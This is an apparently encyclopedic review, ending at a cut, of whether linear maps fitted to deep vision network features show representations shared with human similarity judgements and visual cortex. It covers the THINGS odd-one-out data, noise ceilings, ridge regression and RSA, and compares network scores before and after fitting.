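# Whether fitting a linear map to deep network features reveals representations shared with human vision

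## What a fitted linear map is and what its accuracy can show

A deep neural network for vision is a program that learns from a large collection of images to do some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or matching a photograph to its caption. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which responds to an image with a number called its activation. During the 2010s, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists found that these activations help to predict how people judge images and how the visual areas of the brain respond to them, often better than any other computational model. The predictions are usually best after the researcher uses human data to fit a linear map, which rescales and mixes the activations. Researchers disagree about what success after this fitting means. The network may represent images much as people do, or its activations may just be rich enough to reproduce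 the data when given suitable weights.

Suppose a network layer has p units and receives n images. Its activations form a matrix X, in which each row is the network's representation of one image and each column is a feature, the activations of one unit. The fitted map is a second matrix, W. The product XW describes the same images with new features, each a weighted sum of the original ones. Researchers leave the network unchanged and fit only W to the human data, which are either people's judgements of similarity or recordings of brain activity.

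### The odd-one-out task

The largest set of similarity judgements belongs to THINGS, a database of photographs of everyday objects. A participant sees three images, say a cat, a dog and a sofa, and picks the one least like the other two. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million of these choices, which 12,340 people made online about 1,854 images, each showing a different kind of object. The images can form 1.06 billion different triplets. The data cover less than half a percent of them, but each image appears more than 7,000 times.

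To predict a choice from a network, one first computes a table of similarities, S = XW(XW)ᵀ. The entry for two images is the inner product of their transformed features: multiply the two rows feature by feature and add up the results. The two most similar images in a triplet form a pair and the third is the odd one out. People are less consistent than that, so Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax rule. For images a, b and c,

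P(a is odd) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)].

The more similar b and c are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out. The temperature T controls how random the choices are. When T is close to zero, the image outside the most similar pair is almost always chosen as the odd one out, and when T is very large, each image has about a one-third chance of being chosen. Fitting W means searching for the matrix that maximizes the average log probability of people's choices over the training trials.

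No model can predict every choice, because people disagree. They would mostly agree about a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but much less about a knife, a table and a candelabra. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given this disagreement. Avitan and Golan estimate it from 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people. They set aside one person's answer, check whether it matches the majority vote of the others, and repeat this for every person and triplet. The average agreement is 67.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This estimate is probably slightly low, because the majority answer among 29 people will sometimes differ from the one that most people in a larger group would give.

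The 67.8% ceiling is also a ceiling for predicting people in general. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the person made the same choice 86.3% of the time. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have raised this figure, and they treat it as an upper bound. Even so, a good part of the disagreement behind the 67.8% seems to come from stable differences between individuals. A network that reaches the ceiling with one W for everybody has matched the pooled judgments of many people, which may not closely resemble those of any one participant.

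### How far the map may change the features

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, scored networks on these choices using the original features, which they called "zero-shot" evaluation, and again after fitting W, which they called "linear probing". Elsewhere, "linear probing" usually means training a classifier to predict a label from activations. There are intermediate settings between leaving the features unchanged and mixing them freely, and Avitan and Golan compare four.

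| Form of W | Values to fit for a layer of 1,000 units | What the map can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | Leaves the features unchanged |
| Diagonal | 1,000 | Strengthens or weakens each feature separately |
| Thin rectangular, ten columns | 10,000 | Mixes all the features into ten new ones |
| Full square | 1,000,000 | Mixes all the features into 1,000 new ones |

The diagonal form dates back to at least 2016, when Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths fitted one weight per feature to people's ratings of animal photographs (*Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*). On the THINGS choices, each step down the table raises accuracy.

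To see what the extra freedom does, suppose that network A has two features, one for how much an image looks like an indoor scene and one for how clearly it shows an animal. A cat in a living room scores (2, 1), a dog in a field (0, 1) and a sofa (2, 0). With W fixed to the identity, the similarity is 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 for cat and dog, 4 for cat and sofa, and 0 for dog and sofa. Cat and sofa are the most similar pair, so at a temperature of 1 the dog is the odd one out with probability 0.94. The sofa, which most people would pick, has a probability of 0.05.

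Now let W be diagonal, with 0.5 for the indoor feature and 2 for the animal feature. The three images become (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 0). Cat and dog now have a similarity of 4, cat and sofa 1, dog and sofa 0, and the probability that the sofa is odd is 0.94. (That is more certainty than real participants show. Raising the temperature to about 2.4 would bring it down to 0.68.)

A hypothetical network B, with raw features (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 0) for the same images, gives the human answer without fitting. Evaluating the raw features distinguishes A from B, but evaluation after fitting cannot, because for any matrix W′, the product of diag(0.5, 2) and W′ gives the same results on A's features as W′ gives on B's. The same holds for any further image, as long as B's indoor feature is half of A's and its animal feature is double A's.

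How much this matters depends on how one interprets the original scaling of the features. Peterson and colleagues point out that a network's last layer applies a linear transformation to the features to classify the image. On their view, the features are inputs to such transformations, so it would be odd to insist on one fixed weighting when comparing them with people. Avitan and Golan are wary of flexible fitting, but they grant that there are good reasons for it, since even a model that processes images much as humans do is unlikely to arrive at the human weighting without fitting, and humans differ from one another. However, in network A the indoor setting counts for more than the animal, and the greater weight that W gives the animal comes from fitting W to people's choices.

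A penalty on W limits how much the fit can change the network's representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues add to the fitting objective λ times the sum of W's squared entries, which pulls the whole matrix towards zero. If this penalty is very strong, all similarities vanish and every choice is left to chance. Avitan and Golan instead penalise the squared distance between W and the nearest multiple of the identity, so a very strong penalty brings back the unfitted network. Under their rule, the matrix that repairs network A has a penalty of 1.125λ, and network B, which needs no repair, has none. The fitting therefore still treats the two networks differently, but usually only slightly. Researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best on data outside the training set, and with millions of choices to learn from, that value can be small. The final score also leaves out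 the penalty and counts only correct predictions.

### Brain responses and ridge regression

Some kind of map is hard to avoid with brain data, because no unit in a network corresponds to a known spot in the brain. The recordings mostly come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The target is now a table of responses with a row for each image and a column for each voxel. The prediction is XW, and each column of W holds the weights for one voxel. A whole-brain scan has roughly 100,000 voxels. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on the method, fits a separate regression for each.

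Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training images. With thousands of features and not many more images, it will fit the noise in the recordings as well as the signal. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows all the weights shrink towards zero. A weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty on its size.

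The penalty favors strong features over weak ones, as the toy networks illustrate. Suppose a voxel that responds to animals has a response of 2 to the cat, 2 to the dog and 0 to the sofa, and we predict it from the animal feature alone. Without a penalty, both networks predict it exactly, network A with a weight of 2 and network B with a weight of 1. With λ = 2, the best weights fall to 1 and 0.8, so network A predicts a response of 1 to the cat and the dog, and network B predicts 1.6. Network B does better because its animal feature is larger and needs a smaller weight.

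Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, conclude that the penalty used in fitting is part of the hypothesis and more than a technical aid. Unpenalised regression compares only the spaces that the features span, so two networks whose features span the same space make identical predictions, and no experiment of this kind can distinguish them. A ridge penalty amounts to a prior assumption about how large the weights are likely to be. The features and this assumption together predict a particular distribution of responses, and the data test this combination.

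Analysts set λ in various ways. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) uses one value for 1,000 regions of cortex, chosen from ten candidates. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* tunes the amount of shrinkage separately for every voxel. Both studies first standardise the predictors, giving each the same variance. Standardising is itself a diagonal map. It would make the features of networks A and B identical before the regression, removing the only difference between them that ridge regression could detect.

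Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an alternative that fits no weights. It computes the distances between all pairs of images in the network, does the same for the brain responses, and correlates the two sets of distances. This compares representational geometries, the patterns of distances among the images, without pairing units with voxels. A drawback is that any mismatch in the scaling of features counts fully against the network.

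Much of the recent work on fitted maps relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* describes it as fMRI recordings of eight adults who each viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes over 30 to 40 sessions. More recently, *Local learning is all you need* (2026) fits linear regressions to the 515 images common to the dataset's participants.

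Brain predictions are usually scored by the correlation between predicted and measured responses, which also has a ceiling. If the part of a voxel's response that repeats across viewings has variance s, the noise in each viewing has variance e, and the researcher averages n viewings, the highest expected correlation for any model is √(s / (s + e/n)). When s and e are equal, this is 0.71 for a single viewing and 0.87 for the average of three.

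Nobody observes s and e directly, and they are hard to estimate. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived what the common methods return and checked the results on simulated and real recordings. The methods underestimate the true ceiling in several settings, most clearly when the underlying response changes from trial to trial, as it does when the trials come from different people. One popular method extrapolates from how well other people's recordings predict a held-out person's, and its downward bias may explain why published model scores so often exceed the estimated ceiling. If the estimate is too low, a network can appear to explain all the signal when some is still unexplained. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval. For example, a raw correlation of 0.45 with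 a lower bound of 0.60 would be reported as between 0.45 and 0.75 of what is achievable.

### What held-out testing guards against

The odd-one-out task uses 1,854 images, and some layers have 4,096 units, so the images' activation patterns can be linearly independent. If they are, a full W can exactly reproduce any table of inner products on those images, including one built from scrambled judgements. Accuracy on the training data would then show nothing about the network.

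For this reason, researchers score the map on data that was not used to fit it. If the same photographs appeared in training and test triplets, W could fit quirks of individual images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues, and later Avitan and Golan, use only new photographs in the test triplets. Testing on held-out data does guard against spurious fits. Peterson and colleagues repeated their whole analysis after shuffling the features, either by giving each image the features of another or by scrambling the features within each image. With the same number of weights, the shuffled features explained less than 1% of the variance in held-out ratings, compared with 69% to 84% for the real ones.

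A good held-out score is evidence that the features carry information about what people see in the images, but it does not show that they carry it better, or in a more human way, than another network's features. Networks A and B make the same predictions on every image, so adding more test images would not separate their scores.

Real networks are seldom exact linear transformations of one another, but they can still be hard to tell apart after fitting because noise in human choices hides small differences between them. When Avitan and Golan fitted a full W to each of 20 networks, several came close to the ceiling and none was significantly better than all the rest. When they simulated choices from one of the 20 networks, that network did not always predict the choices best. Models that predict equally well can also differ in how they distribute information across units. *Modeling Visual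 Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two models could predict a neuron identically for all images while one concentrates the relevant information in a handful of units and the other spreads it over thousands. The study therefore also checks how well each model predicts when the regression may use only a few units.

### Three claims that one score can seem to support

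The weakest claim is that the network's features, together with a fitted map, predict human data on new images. A held-out score measures this directly, which is enough for some purposes. For example, an engineer building a brain–computer interface wants accurate predictions and need not care how the network produces them.

A stronger claim is that the features contain the information behind the human responses in a form that a linear map can extract. This is a substantial claim because information can be present without being linearly extractable. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte give the example of the retina, which contains all the visual information a person gets about an object's category, but in a form so tangled that the visual system needs many nonlinear stages to make the category explicit. A network whose features predict well with only a linear map has done some of that untangling.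 Dupré la Tour and colleagues write that a successful prediction shows that "some information represented in the features is also encoded in the brain".

Accurate prediction doesn't establish which information a brain area represents, because features of natural images are correlated. In one demonstration, labels for the objects and actions in film clips predicted responses in areas that process motion and simple visual patterns. When the regression also included a direct measure of motion in the clips, the labels improved the prediction only in areas that respond to particular categories of object. They had predicted responses in the other areas because they were correlated with what the motion measure captured.

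The strongest claim is that the network organises images as people do, with the same things close together and the same distinctions largest. Network A meets the two weaker claims but not this one. This could matter because stronger features are easier to distinguish from noise. If the units in both networks were equally noisy, the animal distinction would be twice as large relative to the noise in B as in A, so it would be easier to tell animals from furniture in later processing that used B.

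The accuracy of a fitted linear map is poor evidence that two representations are organised alike. *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* reports three simulations in which predictions were highly accurate because the two representations were correlated, although they differed systematically in both their geometry and their dimensions. A good linear prediction also doesn't show that two systems compute the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and predicts the hidden layer of one network from that of another. Pairs that computed the same function scored only slightly higher than pairs that computed different ones. The scores depended far more on whether the hidden layers were specific to their task or carried a more general-purpose code.

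Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) argue that one model's significant success does little to constrain theory, and that progress requires testing many models against each other. Such comparisons bear on the claim of shared organisation only if the models still differ after fitting by more than the noise in the data.

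## Fitting network features to human similarity judgements

Early fits of this kind used similarity ratings instead of odd-one-out choices. In 2016 Peterson and colleagues asked people online to rate the similarity of pairs of animal photographs from 0 to 10. The 120 photographs make 7,140 pairs, and ten people rated each pair. *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) added five more sets of 120 photographs: cars, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixed set called "various". This brought the total to 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people.

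### Weighting features to match the ratings

Most of the networks had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each pair of photographs, Peterson and colleagues took the inner product of the features in the last layer before the classification, and measured how much of the variance in the ratings these products explained. VGG, a network from 2014 with 4,096 units in that layer, did best on every set. They then gave each feature k a weight w_k, so that the predicted similarity of images i and j became

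s_ij = Σ w_k f_ik f_jk,

where f_ik is the activation of unit k for image i. Each pair of images is one data point, the products f_ik f_jk are the predictors, and ridge regression finds the weights. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum. The toy network A would need weights of 0.25 and 4, the squares of the factors in its diagonal map, because each feature enters a similarity twice. Real fits can go beyond a diagonal map, since Peterson and colleagues allowed negative weights. If two images share a feature with a negative weight, they become less similar, and no rescaling of the features can produce that effect.

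The table gives the share of variance that VGG explained in each set.

| Image set | Agreement among raters | Original features | Fitted, tested on new pairs | Fitted, tested on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
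| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

On average, fitting raises the variance explained from 0.37 to 0.68. But that second figure holds out pairs of photographs, not photographs. When the fit has to predict the similarity of a particular zebra and a particular bear, the training data usually include ratings of the same zebra with other animals, and of the same bear. In a stricter test, no photograph appeared in both the training and the test pairs, and the average fell to 0.49. The weights still help on every set, but they add about 0.12 instead of 0.31. (A smaller training set may account for part of the drop.)

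Peterson and colleagues also clustered the animals by people's similarity ratings and found nine groups with an obvious meaning. Clustering by VGG's original similarities put zebras next to zebras but lost most of the larger divisions. After fitting, the tree of clusters looked much like the human one. The resemblance is striking, though the weights were fitted to ratings of these same animals.

Their category-learning experiment is a better test, because it used new photographs and a different task. They collected another 120 photographs for each set and computed similarities with the weights they already had. A clustering algorithm then divided each set into two, three or four groups, using either the original similarities or the fitted ones. The 2,880 participants each had to learn one of these divisions by trial and error, pressing a key for each photograph and finding out whether they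 were right. They learned the divisions from the fitted features more easily than those from the original features. In one animal example, the fitted features separated primates from four-legged animals, which the original features had grouped together.

The same experiment included hand-designed image features from before deep learning, which describe edges and local patterns. Fitting these to the ratings made the resulting categories harder to learn. So the weights cannot turn just any set of features into human categories, and VGG's features must already contain some of the information needed, although the category structure is a property of the fitted features.

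The weights were also quite specific to the images that produced them. Weights fitted to the animal ratings explained only 0.02 of the variance for furniture, compared with 0.19 without fitting. Training on five sets and testing on the sixth worked much better, with scores between 0.53 and 0.63. I would be cautious about these scores because the 0.63 for fruits is higher than both the agreement among raters and the 0.53 from fitting to fruits directly.

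Reweighting network features to match human similarity ratings can make them less useful for other tasks. In the 2016 study, Peterson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 19 kinds of animals apart in a new set of photographs. It scored 0.94 with VGG's original features and 0.89 with the reweighted ones. The original weighting suited the task VGG was trained for, and reweighting lost some of that advantage.

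### Whether fitting resembles attention

Peterson and colleagues do not count the need for weights against a network. They compare the weights to attention to dimensions, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky used in the 1980s to explain how people learn categories. Two people who represent a set of tiles in the same way may still sort them differently if one gives more weight to colour and the other to shape. A network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of objects needs many features that are of little use for comparing fruits, and a person comparing fruits would presumably ignore them. On this view the gap between networks and people may be "even smaller than we think".

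They add that reweighting would have failed if the network had encoded the relevant distinctions only in a nonlinear form. That is a fair point in the network's favour. The poor transfer between sets would also be expected if the weights reflect attention to what matters in each context.

The attention account explains the mixed set less well. This set spans categories, much as ImageNet does, so the context gives less reason to change the weights. Yet fitting added 0.17 on new photographs from this set, the largest gain of the six sets. Negative weights are also hard to interpret, because it is unclear what negative attention to a feature would be. Finally, the account covers only weights on existing features, whereas a full matrix can mix thousands of features into new dimensions.

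### Which networks fit the odd-one-out choices best

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the full matrix and compared more than 70 networks on 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They estimated the noise ceiling at 67.2%.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Unfitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet labels | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
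| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet images without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images and captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Without fitting, AlexNet, a small and rather inaccurate classifier, agrees with people more often than CLIP, which learned to match photographs to captions. After fitting, CLIP leads by almost seven points. Fitting cannot add information about an image that the features lack, so CLIP's features must contain more of the information people use, in a form that a linear map can extract. The unfitted scores suggest that this information is less prominent in CLIP's original geometry.

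Better image classification does not make a network match human judgements more closely. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.10 before fitting and 0.22 after. The task format does not explain these low correlations, because when Muttenthaler and colleagues built similar triplets from category labels, where the right answer is known, accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy.

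Architecture made little difference. Sixteen networks with different architectures but the same training objective all scored between 55.0% and 56.1% after fitting. The objective, the quantity that training optimises, mattered more. Before fitting, a ResNet-50 trained with a cosine softmax loss scored 5.2 points higher than one trained with a penalty on large outputs. Fitting cut this difference to 2.5 points.

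Training data had a larger effect, which often remained after fitting. After fitting, a small vision transformer scored 48.3% when trained on the standard ImageNet set and 56.6% when trained on a larger version with many more categories. The networks trained on captions or on billions of labelled images all scored around 60% to 61%. Within this group, increasing the training set from 400 million to 6.6 billion images barely helped, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap. The number of parameters showed no relationship with accuracy.

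They also tested the fitted maps on two other datasets, in which people had arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The maps improved the match there too, without further fitting. Unlike the weights that Peterson and colleagues learned from a single kind of object, these maps were learned from 1,854 very different objects, and they seem to capture something general about human similarity judgements. But the maps were fitted to people's choices, so the result is mainly evidence about the fitted representation.

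### How close the best fits come to the ceiling

Avitan and Golan refitted 20 networks to a larger release of the THINGS choices, with about 4.5 million trials. They also measured how much the full map changed each network's geometry. The measure is one minus the correlation between the image distances before and after fitting, corrected for dependence among the distances, so zero means no change.

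| Network | Unfitted | Diagonal | Thirty columns | Full matrix | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 0.17 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 0.21 |
| DINOv2 L | 41.3% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 0.54 |
| CORnet-S | 43.1% | 48.2% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 0.26 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 51.2% | 50.7% | 0.62 |
| Mean of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 0.44 |

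Avitan and Golan describe the best of these scores as "near–noise-ceiling", which is generous. CLIP ResNet-50 scored 59.6%, about three quarters of the way from chance to the ceiling of 67.8%, but 8.2 points below it. The best of ten further networks, most of them trained on captions, reached 61.3%, which is 6.5 points below the ceiling.

The shortfall could mean that the features lack some of the information people use, or that they hold it in a form that only a nonlinear map could extract. It could also arise because each fit learns from only roughly 1,200 photographs and has to predict choices about the rest. VICE, a model that learns a set of dimensions for each image directly from human choices, reaches about 64%. But it can only make predictions for images in its training data, so its accuracy does not show what a network could achieve on new ones.

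Fitting also brings the networks closer together. The gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 16.8 points to 8.9, and ten of the 20 end up within 1.3 points of each other. Their geometries also converge. DINOv2 and CORnet-S finish about a point apart, but the map changes DINOv2's geometry roughly twice as much as CORnet-S's. The fitted scores alone don't show this difference, which bears directly on whether the original networks organise images as people do.

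Most of the gain from mixing features comes from a fairly small number of dimensions. A map with thirty columns does as well as the full matrix, and slightly better for 16 of the 20 networks.

The fitted score also depends on the fitting procedure. SwAV, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, scored 51.8% in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues and 56.2% in Avitan and Golan's, although its unfitted scores were only about a point apart. The four-point difference in fitted scores is large, because many networks score within two points of each other. Avitan and Golan used more data, a different penalty and a different starting point for W. For VGG-19 the two studies agree to within 0.2 points, so the procedure matters much more for some networks than for others.

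### Why unfitted scores can mislead too

Scores computed from the original features, without fitting, also depend on choices that have little to do with people. VGG's features explained 0.43 of the variance in the animal ratings in a 2016 study and 0.58 in a 2018 study. The later study standardised the features first, and the earlier one describes no such step. This difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Standardising uses no human data, so both scores count as unfitted.

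The similarity measure also matters. Avitan and Golan use inner products, while Muttenthaler and colleagues use cosine similarity for their unfitted scores because it nearly always gives similar or better results. A large component shared by all images affects inner products but not distances. This might be why CLIP ResNet-50 gains almost 12 points from fitting while its distances change little.

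A deeper problem is that a feature's strength may not reflect how much the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. Each property had its own output, and the networks reported both perfectly on new strings, so by design the two were equally important to the task.

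Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one. When they plotted the two directions with the most variance, the strings fell into two clusters that depended entirely on the easy property. Someone looking at this plot might conclude that the network had not learned the hard property, even though its outputs for that property were always correct.

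The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the networks learned the hard property first. Another part of the reason is that a hard property can be computed in several ways, and a network may represent the components instead of the final answer. The gap disappeared when the networks had learned the hard property first and Lampinen and colleagues counted all patterns of the four relevant digits. They found similar biases in other kinds of networks and on vision and language tasks, though some combinations of network and task weakened or reversed them. *Representation biases* (2025) cites work that finds such biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

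In the toy network A, for example, the indoor feature could be twice as strong simply because the network learned it earlier. An unfitted comparison would then give A a lower score because of its training history, and a diagonal map would correct for that. This is a good argument for allowing some flexibility, but it doesn't justify ignoring strength altogether. People may also represent simple or early-learned features more strongly, in which case a good model should match those strengths too.

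### Training human structure into the network

Another option is to change the network itself. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes work that used odd-one-out choices to adjust vision models, which made them better at learning from a few examples and detecting anomalies. It also notes that this alters the models' original behaviour.

In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues (2024) collected new human choices at three levels of abstraction. Some triplets require coarse distinctions, some require fine ones, and some test the boundary between classes. A paper from the same group, published in *Nature* in November 2025, uses such choices to test networks that have acquired human-like structure through training. The researchers first fit a teacher model to the THINGS choices. They then use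 its representation to group ImageNet images and generate many new triplets with the teacher's answers. Other networks learn to reproduce these answers, which changes their internal weights.

The retrained networks agreed better with people on several similarity tasks, including the new one with three levels. They also did better on machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images after only a few examples or handling images unlike those in training. These improvements suggest that how strongly a representation emphasizes different distinctions affects performance, even when a linear map could have recovered the same distinctions from the original features. With few examples, a learner has little data to show that a weak feature is important.

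The result is evidence that the original networks did not already organise images as people do. If they had, the teacher would have had less to correct. The retrained network is a new model, and its agreement with people partly reflects the human choices behind its training.

### Whether networks and people rely on the same dimensions

A single accuracy figure reveals little about which aspects of images a network and a person both represent, so Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to predict the 45 dimensions that VICE had found in human choices, such as animals, food, vehicles and sports. For most networks, a ridge regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the leading dimensions on new images. The fit was worse for less important dimensions, and networks trained only on ImageNet had particular difficulty with sports-related and royal objects. Networks trained on captions or on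 the largest labelled dataset did best.

So the main human dimensions are present in many networks, at least in the sense that a linear map can recover them. This does not show whether they dominate the networks' own similarities.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Florian Mahner and colleagues used VGG-16's original features to generate odd-one-out choices, then extracted dimensions from them with the same kind of method used for human choices. The method requires every image to have a value of zero or more on each dimension, which, as Avitan and Golan note, prevents features from cancelling each other out. Many of the network's dimensions were easy to interpret, but visual properties such as colour and texture played a much larger part than in people, whose dimensions were mostly about meaning. Some dimensions that at first looked alike in the network and in people turned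 out to respond to different things.

This is more direct evidence about the original network than any fitted score, and it suggests that VGG-16 and people organise images differently. The regressions on the VICE dimensions are compatible with that, because a distinction can be easy to extract and still contribute little to the overall similarities. The finding by Lampinen and colleagues leaves some doubt about whether visual properties dominate because the network depends on them more, or because they are simpler and it learned them first.

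## Why very different networks predict visual cortex equally well

Researchers saw signs of the same problem in brain data several years before the THINGS comparisons. A network could contain useful features for a visual area and still match that area poorly until a linear map changed their emphasis. Khaligh-Razavi, Henriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Fixed versus mixed RSA*, compared two versions of representational similarity analysis on fMRI responses to natural images. Fixed RSA is the standard form, and mixed RSA adds a fitted map:

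1. Regression on a set of training images finds one weight for each combination of feature and voxel.
2. These weights turn the network's features for new images into predicted voxel responses.
3. The researcher computes the distances between the new images from the predicted responses and compares them with the distances in the measured ones.

Mixed RSA allows as much mixing as an ordinary regression onto voxels, but it scores the resulting geometry instead of the individual voxels.

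Shallow models worked best for the early visual areas, which respond to edges and simple patterns. One such model, the Gabor wavelet pyramid, is a hand-designed bank of filters that each respond to stripes of a particular orientation, width and position. It did about as well without mixing its features as with it. The higher layers of a deep convolutional network best matched the lateral occipital region, a later area involved in recognising objects. Without mixing, the network's features could not explain the region's geometry.

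Khaligh-Razavi and colleagues suspect that the training set was to blame. The network was trained to distinguish 1,000 categories, and the number of photographs in each reflects neither how often people see such things nor how much they matter to them. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, for example. A network that must separate them may devote many features to fur and snouts, although people have more use for knowing whether something is a face. If this is right, fitting corrects for an odd choice of training images, and the need for it is little evidence against the network itself.

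### Whether the training categories explain the need for fitting

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, provide some of the evidence needed to test this. They compared nine network architectures with the human inferior temporal cortex (IT), a large high-level region that responds to objects and faces. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.24 and 138 million parameters, and all had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Twenty-four people viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places in a scanner. The study also included an untrained copy of each network, with random weights.

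Their fitted map was much less flexible than mixed RSA. They reduced each layer to its first 100 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. They found these components using 3,020 other photographs of things common in everyday life. They then gave each component one non-negative weight, chosen so that the weighted distances between images best matched those in IT, and used further weights to combine the layers. Every test used people and images not used in the fitting.

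The table gives the average share of the explainable variance in IT's distances that the networks captured.

| | Original features in each layer | Reweighted components |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained networks | 0.19 | 0.48 |

(The paper gives the figure for trained networks with their original features as 0.19 in one sentence and 0.21 in another. Both columns include fitted weights for combining the layers.)

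Fitting helped untrained networks, which have learned no categories, so unbalanced training categories can't be the only problem. But it helped trained networks about three times as much, so most of the benefit depends on features learned in training, as the category argument would predict.

Other evidence supports the argument less well. Fitting also improved the match with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where the frequency of object categories should hardly matter. In the odd-one-out comparisons, SimCLR, which was trained without category labels, gained more than twice as much from fitting as a ResNet-50 trained with them. Learning to tell categories apart therefore cannot be the whole cause, although both networks saw photographs with the same unnatural mix of subjects.

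Choosing better directions improves the match with IT even before any fitting to IT within the layers. When Storrs and colleagues gave all 100 components equal weight, the trained networks' correlation with IT rose by 25.5%. The components came from photographs of everyday categories, so using them could be the correction that Khaligh-Razavi and colleagues had in mind. However, the untrained networks improved too. A comparison with components from ImageNet photographs is needed to tell whether the choice of categories mattered or whether dropping the minor directions was enough.

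The category argument probably explains part of the need for fitting. Whether fitting is acceptable depends on the research question. Storrs and colleagues describe two imaginary networks with filters for oriented edges. In one, the filters cover all orientations equally, and in the other, most of them respond to a single orientation. The second has "the right features in the wrong proportions", and a linear map can correct this. Researchers can reasonably allow the correction if they want to know how complex the features in a brain area are. But if they are asking whether visual experience explains the proportions found in the brain, fitting would remove what they are trying to study.

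### How strong the tie between architectures is

Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed in how well they matched IT by more than the normal variation between people. After reweighting, every pair was statistically equivalent by this standard. For three of the nine networks, the fitted score was indistinguishable from the lower bound of the noise ceiling, which is how well other people's data predict a new person's. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy was significantly related to the match. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the properties the architectures share, such as many successive layers of local filters, matter more than their differences.

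The tie is real, but the experiment could only have detected large differences. Even before reweighting, 28 of the 36 pairs of networks showed no clear difference. The experiment used only 62 images, all of isolated objects or scenes on a grey background, with 12 in each test set. The margin for calling two networks equivalent came from the variation between people, which measurement noise inflates. The fitted networks explain an average of 48% of the explainable variance, although Storrs and colleagues describe this as most of it. Better data might reveal differences between the networks in the variance they don't yet explain.

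The results are still hard to attribute to a very flexible map. The map has 100 non-negative weights per layer, so it can strengthen or weaken existing directions but cannot create arbitrary new ones. Fitting it also left the untrained networks far behind the trained ones.

Fitting also helped Storrs and colleagues recover a pattern found in earlier studies, in which early layers match early visual areas best and later layers match later ones. With the original features, the best match with V1 lay 59% of the way through the network on average, and the best match with IT lay at 56%. After reweighting, the peaks moved to 48% for V1 and 70% for IT. Without fitting, they would have missed this correspondence, or at least would have needed more data to find it.

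### Ties among hundreds of networks

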